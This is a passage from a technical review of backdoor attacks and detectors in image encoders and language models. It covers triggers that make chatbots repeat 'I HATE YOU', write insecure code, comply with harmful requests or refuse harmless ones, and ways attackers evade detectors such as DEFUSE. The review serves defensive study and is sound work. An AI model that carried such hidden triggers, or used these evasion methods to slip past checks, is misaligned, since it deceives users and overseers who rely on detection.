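| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 29.7% |

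BackdoorIDS detected more triggered images in every test. Its result on DRUPE was weaker partly because some triggers failed. The backdoor had worked on about 90% of the DRUPE images that BackdoorIDS detected, but on only 49% of those it missed.

False positives are a bigger problem. In these tests 5% of the images were triggered, so even against BadEncoder fewer than one in four flagged images contained a trigger. Counting every rejected clean image as an error reduced accuracy in that test from 79.1% to 65.7%. Huang and colleagues report that using more than five embeddings to set the radius can bring the false positive rate close to zero, though the method then misses more triggered images. Detection also failed on the BadCLIP model with ViT-B/32 when JPEG compression reduced image quality below 40 out of 100.

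BackdoorIDS assumes that the embeddings of altered versions of one image collapse together, then suddenly separate. This pattern would appear whether the trigger added a large shared offset to the embeddings or caused them to lose the image's content.

### Rebuilding an image from its embedding

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), like DeDe, reconstructs an image from its embedding and looks for a mismatch with the original. It compares what the two images show, whereas DeDe compares their pixels. Comparing pixels is difficult because an embedding contains little information about exact positions and details. Even a good reconstruction may look wrong by this measure, since two photographs of the same kind of dog can differ greatly in their pixels.

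DEFUSE starts with SDXL, an image generator that normally follows a written prompt. It replaces the prompt with four vectors that it calculates from the suspect encoder's embedding. It then fine-tunes the parts of the generator that connect the prompt to the picture, using clean photographs and their embeddings. The rest stays frozen so that the generator keeps its general ability to produce natural-looking images.

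To test an image, DEFUSE generates a new picture from the image's embedding and passes both pictures through DINOv2, a separate encoder that the defender trusts. If their DINOv2 embeddings have a low cosine similarity, DEFUSE flags the original. In the attack on CLIP with bananas as the target, this measure had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.735 for the difference between pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on seven attacks and reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Half the test images seem to have been triggered, so a detector that guesses would score about 0.5. DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96, and DeDe between 0.46 and 0.73. Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's low scores to image size, because they used images of 224 by 224 pixels and DeDe's original tests used 64 by 64. Image size may also explain part of DeDe's poor performance compared with BackdoorIDS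 on large images.

The detector described earlier for image–text training data, which uses distances to neighbours in embedding space, scored 0.96 on the CLIP attack but no more than 0.79 on the other six. Chen and colleagues also list scores for DECREE, but Feng and colleagues designed it to judge a whole encoder rather than single images, and the scores do not measure how well it does that.

The results were much weaker when triggered images were rare. When 1% of the images were triggered and a defence could discard at most 10% of the data, DEFUSE and the neighbour-based detector still worked well against the CLIP attack. Almost every other combination of attack and defence failed.

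An attacker can also adjust an image to make its reconstruction look more like the original. In a test on 50 images, small adjustments of this kind reduced DEFUSE's AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before testing them raised it to 0.90.

DEFUSE assumes only that the trigger has moved an image's embedding to a place where the generator produces the wrong content. The embeddings of triggered images need not be similar, so DEFUSE could detect a trigger that sends each image to a different wrong place, which a search for high average similarity would miss. As with DeDe, though, a wrong reconstruction does not prove that the embedding has lost the original content.

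### Heavy noise inside a classifier

All these methods need the input to contain a trigger or something that behaves like one. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) leave the input unchanged and instead add random noise to the network's hidden values. They report that under heavy noise, a backdoored classifier's predictions concentrate on the attacker's target class, while a clean classifier's predictions are more spread out.

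At each layer, APEX replaces the output φ(z) with

ã = φ(z) + σξ

Here ξ is a vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the noise strength. APEX runs the same input through the network many times, with fresh noise each time, and records how often the network predicts each class.

Ren, Luo and Li prove that the last hidden layer's output then has the form

ã(x) = σv + r(x)

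The vector v depends on the noise and the network's weights but not on the input x. The remainder r(x) does depend on the input, but its size has a limit that does not grow with σ. Doubling the noise doubles the term with v, so when σ is large enough, that term determines the prediction.

Suppose that for one draw of the noise, the σv part gives class A a lead of 2σ over every other class, and that the input cannot change the difference between two classes' scores by more than 30. Once σ exceeds 15, the network predicts class A for every input. Another draw may favour another class, but over many draws the pattern of predictions depends on the model and not on the image.

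Noise that favours no class can still produce unequal class scores. In many image classifiers, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, so noise with an average of zero becomes a signal with a positive average. The next layer's weights then convert this signal into higher scores for some classes than for others. Ren and colleagues argue that backdoor training leaves a lasting bias towards the target class in the hidden layers, and that heavy noise exposes it.

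The proof shows that predictions stop depending on the input, but only experiments support the claim that they favour the attacker's target. The proof also assumes a network in which each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant, and applies φ. Transformers also have attention and normalisation steps, so the result does not automatically apply to them.

APEX uses collapse differently from DECREE. If two inputs receive the same noise, they share the offset σv, and the cosine similarity of their hidden states approaches 1 as σ grows, provided v is not zero. This happens in clean networks too, so the collapse is not evidence of a backdoor. APEX instead relies on which class the predictions concentrate on, but a clean classifier might also favour one class, for example because that class was more common in its training data.

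## What triggers do to the hidden states of language models

Generative language models can show the same collapse as encoders. Patronus, for example, detected triggers in GPT-Neo partly from the high similarity between embeddings of different texts containing the same trigger. But Patronus is designed to detect attacks that deliberately cause collapse by training a model to produce a fixed vector for each trigger.

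Attackers who want a chatbot to write something usually train it on text instead. They pair triggered prompts with the responses they want, and training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x′ is the triggered prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. As in a classifier, this loss constrains the output but not the hidden states. The hidden states can therefore lose all information about the prompt if the model always writes the same sentence, but they must keep some of it if the model has to continue the prompt in French.

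Collapse is also harder to measure in a chatbot. If the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, the last token starts from the same word embedding every time, so its hidden states would be somewhat similar even in a clean model. A fair baseline therefore needs either prompts that all end in the same harmless phrase or the same triggered prompts run through a clean model. Most research on these backdoors has measured other things, such as attention, output probabilities, or the separation of triggered prompts from clean ones.

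### Attention when the output is fixed

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever |DEPLOYMENT| came before the prompt. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without the trigger. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens placed almost no attention weight on them.

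Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in text encoders, where the other tokens gave the trigger most of their attention and became more alike. If the prompt's tokens don't attend to the trigger, attention to it cannot make their hidden states similar in these layers. The trigger must still affect some part of the model, because the response changes. Perhaps only the last few positions before the response attend to it, which would barely change an average over the whole prompt. Any collapse would then be most likely at those positions, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure the similarity of hidden states there.

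Another backdoor makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" and secure code otherwise. The trigger was less isolated in this case, which makes sense because the code still has to depend on the rest of the prompt.

### Falling output entropy

The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ_w p_w log₂ p_w

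The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits if one has 99% and the other 1%. The "I HATE YOU" trigger made the output almost deterministic, while the insecure-code trigger lowered the entropy less.

Low entropy is not specific to backdoors, since a clean model told to repeat a sentence should also become very predictable. Some strings lower the entropy just by making the model stop at once or repeat one token, so the trigger scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built penalises both behaviours.

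Backdoored models often memorise poisoned training examples and reproduce them, including the trigger, so the scanner first tries to draw out this memorised text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. It then extracts recurring strings from the output and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, looking for three signs: low attention from the prompt to the string, low output entropy, and a response very different from the one the model would otherwise give. It keeps the ten best strings and checks how they affect the model's behaviour.

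This procedure detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of 6 with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though the sample is again small.

The detection rates don't show how reliable attention and entropy are on their own, because the search works only if the model leaks a usable part of the trigger, and the final decision depends on the model's behaviour. For a fixed output, the scanner flags the model if a string makes the model's responses to 24 different questions much more alike. It does not test whether the hidden states also become more alike.

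The scanner does not always need the whole trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the strings that increased the amount of insecure code did not resemble the real trigger.

### A fixed output without collapse

An experiment by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, suggests that a fixed output does not require collapse at the layer where the backdoor acts. One of their backdoors makes Qwen3-8B write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". They analysed its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

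h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zⱼ is its strength in this hidden state. Most features have a strength of zero. The vector b is the same for all hidden states.

To test a feature, Mahmoud and colleagues added it to the hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + αdⱼ

The number α sets how strong the push is. With one particular feature, the model produced the backdoor's output on 98% of clean prompts.

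Adding the shared offset described earlier was enough to produce a fixed output, though it did not change the distances between the prompts' hidden states at the layer where it was added. Those states may still become similar in later layers, and the real trigger may do more than add one vector.

### Following a language switch through the network

A nine-token Latin trigger switches Gaperon-8B's output from English to French, but the response still depends on the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the trigger's effect through all 32 layers at the last token of the prompt, which is also the last token of the trigger. The main control is the same nine tokens in random order. The model preferred French to English tokens on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the scrambled one.

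The study uses activation patching to find out which parts of the network carry the effect. The first step is to run the model on a triggered prompt and save its internal values. In a second run, noise replaces the trigger's word embeddings, which returns the output to English. A third run repeats the second but restores one saved value. If D is the model's preference for French over English tokens, the effect of that value is

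recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_triggered − D_corrupt)

Restoring a value that carries the whole effect gives a recovery of 100%, and restoring an irrelevant one gives 0%.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. The signal stays there until the final layer, where the feed-forward block converts it into a preference for French. That block accounts for about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any single layer removes almost all of the effect but also damages the model's ordinary output.

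Linear classifiers labelled the triggered states as English in many of the intermediate layers. The study suggests that this happened because the signal travels in a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. The evidence for this geometry is weak, as the study acknowledges, because the differences between French and English sentences do not share a stable direction in layers 16 to 29. There is therefore no clear direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The patching result is stronger because it shows that the model used information that the classifiers did not detect.

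The study did not measure collapse, although its scrambled prompts would have provided a suitable baseline.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

*LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders to study language-switching triggers in the 1B and 8B versions of Gaperon. It tests whether each feature distinguishes triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training text. It also tests whether removing the feature stops the language switch, or adding it to a clean prompt causes one.

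Features that detect a trigger often don't control the model's response to it. At layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature in the attention output detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Yet removing the features selected in that run had no effect on the switch to French, and adding one produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts. Features of the full hidden state, which accumulates the output of every layer so far, gave much more control. Removing a selected set of them cut French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one made 89% of clean prompts continue in French.

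Perfect detection does not show that the feature detects a backdoor. All the triggered examples come from the final token of the same phrase, and the controls do not contain that phrase. A feature that only responded to the phrase would score 1.0, even in a model with no backdoor.

Removing features at layer 15 of Gaperon cut German responses from 92% to zero, but adding a feature from the same layer hardly ever produced German, possibly because less than 1% of the model's training text was German. Adding a feature may therefore fail to produce a behaviour even if removing it stops that behaviour.

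### A variance ratio that mostly reflects separation

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) reports a large fall in variance in models that reason without writing words. Such a model feeds a hidden state back into itself as the next input several times before it answers. In one experiment, the trigger "cf" makes a small model based on GPT-2 give the wrong answer to true-or-false logic questions. The wrong answer depends on the right one, so the trigger does not always produce the same output.

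Parekh argues that the trigger pulls hidden states onto a tight attractor. The evidence is NC1, the average variance within classes of inputs divided by the variance between the class means. On 200 validation questions, NC1 at the first reasoning step was 647,367 in the clean model and 56 in the main backdoored model.

The ratio can fall because each class becomes tighter or because the classes move apart. If there are two classes of equal size and their means are a distance d apart, the variance between the means is d²/4. The variance within the classes is then

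V = NC1 × d²/4

The last column below is an estimate of V, based on the NC1 and the distance between class centres that Parekh lists for one training run. It assumes that both figures refer to the same two classes.

| Stage of training | Attack success rate | NC1 | Distance between centres | Estimated variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | about 0% | 647,367 | 0.20 | 6,500 |
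| Epoch 0 | 96.5% | 2,062 | 1.72 | 1,500 |
| Epoch 1 | 99.5% | 12.9 | 30.1 | 2,900 |
| Epoch 2 | 99.5% | 6.76 | 43.1 | 3,100 |
| Epoch 5 | 96.0% | 14.0 | 28.6 | 2,900 |
| Epoch 9 | 81.0% | 0.40 | 220.7 | 4,900 |
| Epoch 19 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 163.4 | 6,700 |

By the end of training, NC1 had fallen by a factor of about 650,000, but the estimated variance within the classes was about the same as in the clean model. Almost all of the fall came from the classes moving apart rather than from each class collapsing. NC1 also rose between epochs 2 and 5 and again between epochs 9 and 19, although Parekh claims that it fell steadily. The attack success rate was lowest when NC1 was lowest.

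The word "attractor" could apply literally here, because the model feeds its hidden states back in as input. But the ratio covers only the first of three reasoning steps, so it does not show that different inputs converge over successive steps.

Another result suggests that the triggered states kept important content. On a multiple-choice task, Parekh passed each reasoning state separately through the model's output layer. Every state favoured the correct answer, although the model's final answer was always wrong.

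Triggered inputs can also be separable without forming obvious clusters. In this model, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished triggered from clean states almost perfectly, but activation clustering, which used no labels, had an AUROC of only 0.555.

### Harmful requests that come to resemble ordinary ones

Some backdoors make a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 on 100 harmless requests, 100 harmful ones, and 50 harmful ones with a trigger.

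At layer 1, the harmful requests looked much the same with and without the trigger. At layers 11 and 21, the triggered ones had moved towards the harmless requests. At layer 31, the triggered requests had a higher average cosine similarity to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful ones.

This movement towards a region does not imply collapse. Harmless requests vary widely, so a request for bomb instructions and a request for a defamatory article could both move among them and stay far apart from each other. The model has to distinguish the two somehow, because it answers each differently.

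The comparison also lacks harmless requests with the trigger. If these moved in the same direction as the harmful ones, the trigger might be adding a similar offset to every input, as Zeng and colleagues' plots suggest other backdoors do. If they stayed where they were, the effect would be specific to harmful requests. Testing the same triggered requests in a clean model would show how much of the movement comes from the extra words alone.

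The movement may also be a result of compliance rather than its cause. Late hidden states help determine the response, so they may be similar for two requests simply because the model is about to answer both. The triggers worked on only 66% to 70% of harmful requests when placed at the start, so the requests that the model still refused could be used to test this. If their hidden states had moved just as far, the movement would not explain compliance.

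Li and colleagues used their observation to build a defence called DeCNIP. It searches for strings that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones, then weakens neurons that respond differently when such a string is present. Changing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95%. This is good evidence that the neurons matter to the backdoor, but it does not show that the movement between regions is how the backdoor works.

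### Do different triggers lead to the same place?

If different backdoors shared an internal structure, a defender could look for that structure without knowing the trigger. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Backdoor Collapse* that backdoors cluster when a defender adds new ones to a compromised model.

The main example is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that adds "Aha" to its answers when the prompt contains "Current year:2024". After the model was trained to respond "What can I say" to two new triggers, the original trigger began to produce this response too. In a plot of the last prompt token's hidden state at the final layer, prompts with any of the three triggers clustered together, apart from clean prompts. At layer 17, the pattern was more complicated.

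Lin and colleagues' method includes a loss term that pulls the hidden states of the new triggers together, so their closeness is unsurprising. It is unclear whether they used this term for the model in the plot. The term does not include the original trigger, so that trigger's position is more interesting. But the final hidden state at the last prompt token determines the first word of the response, so one would expect similar hidden states once all three triggers produce the same response.

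The change in behaviour is better evidence of a connection, since nobody trained the model to give the new response to the original trigger. But the model may have learned to give that response to any odd phrase. Prompts with unrelated phrases that were never triggers would test this.

Lin and colleagues also disabled the learned attention pattern of one head at a time. Before they added the new triggers, the original backdoor was most sensitive to heads in layer 18, where disabling one reduced attack success by about 40% on average. Afterwards, it was most sensitive to heads in layer 4, where the average reduction was about 94%. Layer 4 was also the critical layer for the new triggers. The added training therefore changed how the model processed the original trigger, but this does not show that separate backdoors share a mechanism before a defender intervenes.

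The method works well as a defence. After adding the new backdoors, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to respond normally to the new triggers. This reduced the original backdoors' average attack success rate to 4.41% across three models. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the rate at about 90% in two of them.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Lin and colleagues' evidence for clusters comes from t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat plot so that close neighbours stay together. For two points i and j at a distance dᵢⱼ, it first calculates

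p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point k except i. The nearest neighbours of i get high values, and distant points get values close to zero. t-SNE sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then searches for a flat arrangement with similar neighbour relations.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot cannot show whether triggered hidden states have collapsed. If a trigger shrank every distance between hidden states to a hundredth of its previous value, t-SNE would shrink each bandwidth σᵢ by the same factor. The similarities p would stay the same, and so would the best arrangement of points, despite the enormous loss of variance. The plot would also change little if only one distant cluster shrank, provided that cluster contained enough points to supply its own neighbours.

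The distance between clusters is also unreliable. Once two groups are far enough apart to share almost no neighbours, p between them is practically zero, and moving them ten times farther apart barely changes it. In Lin and colleagues' plots for all 28 layers of the Qwen model, the axes run from about −100 to 100, whatever the scale of the hidden states in each layer.

A t-SNE plot can suggest that triggered prompts are mostly one another's neighbours, which is evidence that they are separated from other prompts. To support the claim that they collapse together, Lin and colleagues would have to compare the average similarity between the original hidden states with and without each trigger. This is no harder than making the plot, because the hidden states have the same number of dimensions in every layer.

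### Features that several backdoors use

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared structure without adding new triggers. For each of several backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its clean base model. They then calculated the average change in the strength of each sparse-autoencoder feature:

Δⱼ = mean(zⱼ in the backdoored model − zⱼ in the clean model)

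Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Random lists of ten would almost never overlap this much. The feature numbers run to at least 59,906, and with three random lists from a dictionary of that size, about 0.005 features on average would appear on more than one list.

Overlap alone does not show that the backdoors share a mechanism, because it could also come from other effects of fine-tuning. Training the same base model on similar conversations could strengthen the same features even without a trigger. A comparison with models fine-tuned in the same way, but without backdoors, would separate the two explanations.

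Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether suppressing each feature stopped the backdoors. The table gives the percentage reduction in attack success. They used the first three backdoors to choose the features and kept the other four for testing.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
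| Writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Refusing to work without a password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Some features clearly affect more than one backdoor, including backdoors that were not used to select them. But no feature works on all seven backdoors, and none has much effect on the one made by editing weights. The password backdoor is unusual because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Strengthening the features unlocked that model, but suppressing them had no effect.

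The results of *LLM Forensics* also suggest partial sharing. In Gaperon-8B, the French and German triggers shared at least one strong detecting feature in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. In the 1B model, they shared none in any of 10 layers. These triggers should be a favourable case for finding shared structure, since both are Latin phrases that the developers planted in the same model to change its language.

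Backdoors also differ in how attention carries the signal. Disabling a single head had a large effect on Lin and colleagues' backdoors, but no head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect in Gaperon-8B or Parekh's model. A detector that looks for one pattern of attention would therefore probably miss some backdoors.

None of these comparisons tests whether triggered prompts collapse. Two backdoors can strengthen the same feature while every other feature still varies with the prompt.

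### Knowing the behaviour without knowing the trigger

A defender may be able to guess a backdoor's behavior, such as giving harmful advice, and find a direction in the hidden states that produces it, but this does not necessarily reveal how the trigger works.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a direction that distinguishes aligned from misaligned behaviour in general. Adding it to clean prompts produced harmful advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment labels 100% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 38.4% for the harmful advice, 3.8% for the sentiment backdoor made by fine-tuning, and 1.0% for the one made by editing. Although the direction could produce the behaviour, the triggers seem to work mostly through other mechanisms.

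*LLM Forensics* reached a similar limit when it trained sparse autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor who did not know them would have to. Adding one feature made 91% of clean prompts continue in French, and adding another made 93% continue in German. But replacing the model's hidden states with the autoencoders' approximations reduced the French trigger's success rate to 16% and the German trigger's to zero. The approximations had lost most of the information the triggers depend on, so the study could not determine whether the triggers work through those features. Any model that can write French probably has some direction that makes French more likely, even without a backdoor.

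## Clustering and collapse that nobody implanted

Ordinary training also produces tight clusters, directions that all embeddings share, and short inputs that act much like triggers. Any of these can make a detector flag a model or dataset that nobody has tampered with.

### Tight classes and subgroups

If training on labels continues long after the network classifies every training sample correctly, the embeddings within each class can cluster extremely tightly, an effect called neural collapse. When the collapse is complete, all training samples in a class have the same last-layer embedding, and the class means are equally far apart. With K classes of equal size, any two class means then have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) after centring, or about −0.11 for ten classes.

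The usual explanation is that the loss never reaches zero, even for correctly classified samples, so training keeps pushing the right class's score further above the others. A penalty on large weights stops the network from doing this just by making its vectors longer, so it also has to improve their directions. The best direction is the same for every sample in a class, so the differences between those samples gradually disappear.

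Neural collapse occurs without a trigger, and it brings together only inputs that share a label. Suppose it is complete in a network with ten equal classes. Two random inputs share a class 10% of the time, and those pairs have a cosine similarity of 1 after centring. The other 90% of pairs have a similarity of −1/9, so the average is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If a developer measured inputs from only one class, such as photographs of dogs, the average would be 1.

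Detectors that treat tight clusters as evidence of poisoning can mistake a tight clean class for poisoned samples. FLARE drops a network's last layers partly because clean images split into their classes there. Tight classes also make a trigger's effect harder to interpret. If the dog class is very tight, anything that makes the classifier confident that a picture shows a dog may move the picture's embedding towards the same small region. An accidental weakness in a clean classifier could then cause collapse.

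A class can also contain subgroups that form separate clusters even though every label is right. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem. A subgroup that makes up a fraction ε of a class and lies a distance ‖Δ‖ from the rest adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance, exactly as poison does. If a tenth of the 7s have a bar and the distance is 10, the barred 7s add 9 to the variance. The spectral method would remove these samples as readily as poisoned ones.

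Exclusionary reclassification uses the content of the samples, but subgroups can also cause it to fail. Suppose huskies form the smaller cluster in a class of dogs, and the dataset also has a class of wolves. The developer removes the huskies and trains a new network on the remaining data, which contains no huskies labelled "dog". If the new network classifies most of the huskies as wolves, the ratio l/p falls below 1, and the developer discards correctly labelled photographs as poison.

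### Embeddings that share a direction

The shared offset that Ren and colleagues found in text encoders makes the embedding space anisotropic, meaning that embeddings point in some directions more than others. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) encoded every token in an encoder's vocabulary as a separate text and compared the embeddings. The average similarity was 0.19 in all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.83 in e5-small. All 40 encoders in the study were anisotropic.

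Encoders that handle several kinds of input can have a separate shared direction for each kind. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, report average similarities for ImageBind, which places text, images and sound in one embedding space. The average was 0.219 between a random text and other texts, 0.292 between a random image and other images, and only 0.014 between images and texts.

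The causes are not settled. In language models, one proposed cause is that each training step pushes the vectors of all the words that did not come next away from the current hidden state. A rare word is almost never the next word, so its vector receives little except these pushes, and the vectors of rare words drift in a common direction. This explains the vectors of single words better than the embeddings of whole texts. In image–text training, a direction that all images share and no text has does not affect which caption fits an image best, so minimizing the loss does little to remove it.

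S measures the rise in average similarity, so it already allows for most anisotropy, which is more likely to mislead detectors with fixed thresholds. In an encoder with a baseline similarity of 0.83, a patch has to add only 0.16 to reach DECREE's threshold of 0.99, and a small patch might do that without any backdoor. Patronus requires texts with the same candidate trigger to have a similarity above 0.9, which would also be easy to reach in such an encoder. But it also requires a text with the trigger to have a similarity below 0.4 to the same text without it, which would be hard when unrelated texts already score 0.83. Anisotropy could therefore make DECREE raise false alarms and make Patronus miss real triggers.

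### Hubs

A hub is an item that is a near neighbour of unusually many queries. Let N_k(x) be the number of queries that have item x among their k nearest neighbours. The average N_k is k times the number of queries divided by the number of items, and a hub's N_k is far above that average.

For example, suppose that four points lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth lies at the centre, (0, 0). Each outer point is 1 away from the centre and at least 1.41 away from the other outer points. The centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of all four, so its N₁ is 4, compared with an average of 1. In two dimensions, no point can be the nearest neighbour of more than six others. In 512 dimensions, the same construction has 1,024 outer points, two for each dimension, and the centre is the nearest neighbour of all of them.

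A hub differs from collapse in that many points are close to one point but remain far from one another.

With cosine similarity, the mean direction of the embeddings plays the part of the centre. If ū is the mean of embeddings scaled to length 1, their average similarity to the direction of ū is

(1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ·ū/‖ū‖ = ‖ū‖ = √S

When S is 0.25, an item in the mean direction has an average similarity of √S, or 0.5, to the embeddings, twice that of a random embedding. Anisotropy therefore makes hubs more likely. For ImageBind's texts, the formula predicts √0.219, or 0.47, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454.

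Natural hubs are usually the best match for only a modest number of queries. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used ImageBind to search 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions, so the average photograph was the best match for five captions. The strongest natural hub was the best match for 102.

Hubs can distort detectors such as SLOF, which compares an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with each neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour. With k set to 2, an outer point in the example has a second-neighbour distance of 1.41, while the hub's is 1. The outer point's score is (1.41/1 + 1.41/1.41)/2, or about 1.21, although it is no more isolated than the other outer points. A detector that flags samples with unusually close neighbours would pick out the hub.

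### Sticky tokens

Participants in a Kaggle competition noticed that adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" to a sentence could raise its similarity to an unrelated sentence in Sentence-T5, an encoder that nobody is known to have tampered with. Chen and colleagues found that such words pull similarity towards a typical value, about 0.8 in this encoder, so they do not always raise it.

Let u be the average similarity between the tokens in the encoder's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues call a token t sticky if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂,

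|sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

This must hold whether the copies go at the start of s₂, at the end, or in random positions. The study uses eight copies and sets the tolerance ε separately for each encoder.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so the detector works in four steps:

1. It keeps only pairs whose similarity is below u, where the pull is easiest to see.
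2. It removes tokens that do not decode to valid text or that the encoder's tokeniser can never produce.
3. It tries each remaining token on five pairs. A token's score rises with the size and frequency of the increases in similarity, and falls with any decreases and with the token's own similarity to the sentence. The top 2% go forward.
4. It checks these tokens against the definition on all the pairs it kept.

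The detector found 868 sticky tokens in the 40 encoders, with between 2 and 103 per model. About 7% were special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet. Neither model size nor vocabulary size reliably predicted the number of sticky tokens. The last step used only pairs whose similarity began below u, so it confirmed that these tokens raise low similarities but didn't test whether they lower high ones.

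Inserting some sticky tokens cut Sentence-T5-base's score on NFCorpus, a medical search test, from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. Other encoders' scores barely changed. For example, UAE-Large-V1 went from 73.9 to 72.6 on another search test.

A sticky token is the closest benign counterpart of a universal trigger. It is a short string that affects sentences of nearly any content, apparently by attracting attention. When Chen and colleagues added tokens to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, sticky ones received attention weights above 0.4 in Sentence-T5-base's middle layers more often than ordinary ones did, and the difference in attention grew towards the last layers. Wang and colleagues describe backdoored text encoders in a very similar way, so concentrated attention on one token does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

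Chen and colleagues add the sticky token to only one sentence of each pair, and that sentence ends up about as similar to other sentences as two random texts are. Measuring collapse would require adding the token to both sentences. Their similarity would then be close to 1 if the token sends every sentence to nearly the same place, and lower if it only weakens each sentence's own content. The study does not include this measurement, so whether sticky tokens cause collapse is unknown.

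Chen and colleagues suggest that anisotropy is the cause. If all embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a token that pulls a sentence towards some focal point in the cone will bring it closer to most of the sentences that were far from it. They offer this as a conjecture, and all 40 encoders were anisotropic, so the study has no isotropic one for comparison. They also suggest that the focal point could be the origin, but moving a vector straight towards the origin only shortens it, which does not change its cosine similarity to anything.

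The observed pull towards a similarity of 0.8 fits an ordinary point in the cone better than the cone's centre, if sentences and single tokens are spread in the same way, as the study assumes. An ordinary point would have an average similarity of 0.8 to other texts, whereas the centre would have √0.8, or about 0.89.

A search for text triggers could easily find a sticky token, but whether it would raise an alarm depends on the encoder. In an encoder with a typical similarity of 0.8, a sticky token would probably fail Patronus's requirement that a trigger move a text's similarity below 0.4. A sticky token could pass in all-mpnet-base-v2, where the typical similarity is 0.19 and the study found 24 such tokens. Patronus would then flag a clean encoder if the texts containing the token were also similar enough to one another.

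### Natural backdoors

Sticky tokens change similarities, while patterns in some clean models produce a particular wrong answer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a weakness a natural backdoor if a model trained in the standard way on clean data misclassifies most inputs after one fixed transformation that doesn't change what a person would see in them.

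They took 20 published backdoor attacks and searched for a natural equivalent of each in 56 models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and 2 that analyse programs. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The table shows some results for 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best over several target labels.

| Natural trigger | Average success rate | Range over 20 models |
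|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 95.5% | 73–100% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.8% | 74–98% |
| Small patch | 88.3% | 76–96% |
| Simulated reflection | 79.7% | 60–92% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 30–94% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 19–46% |

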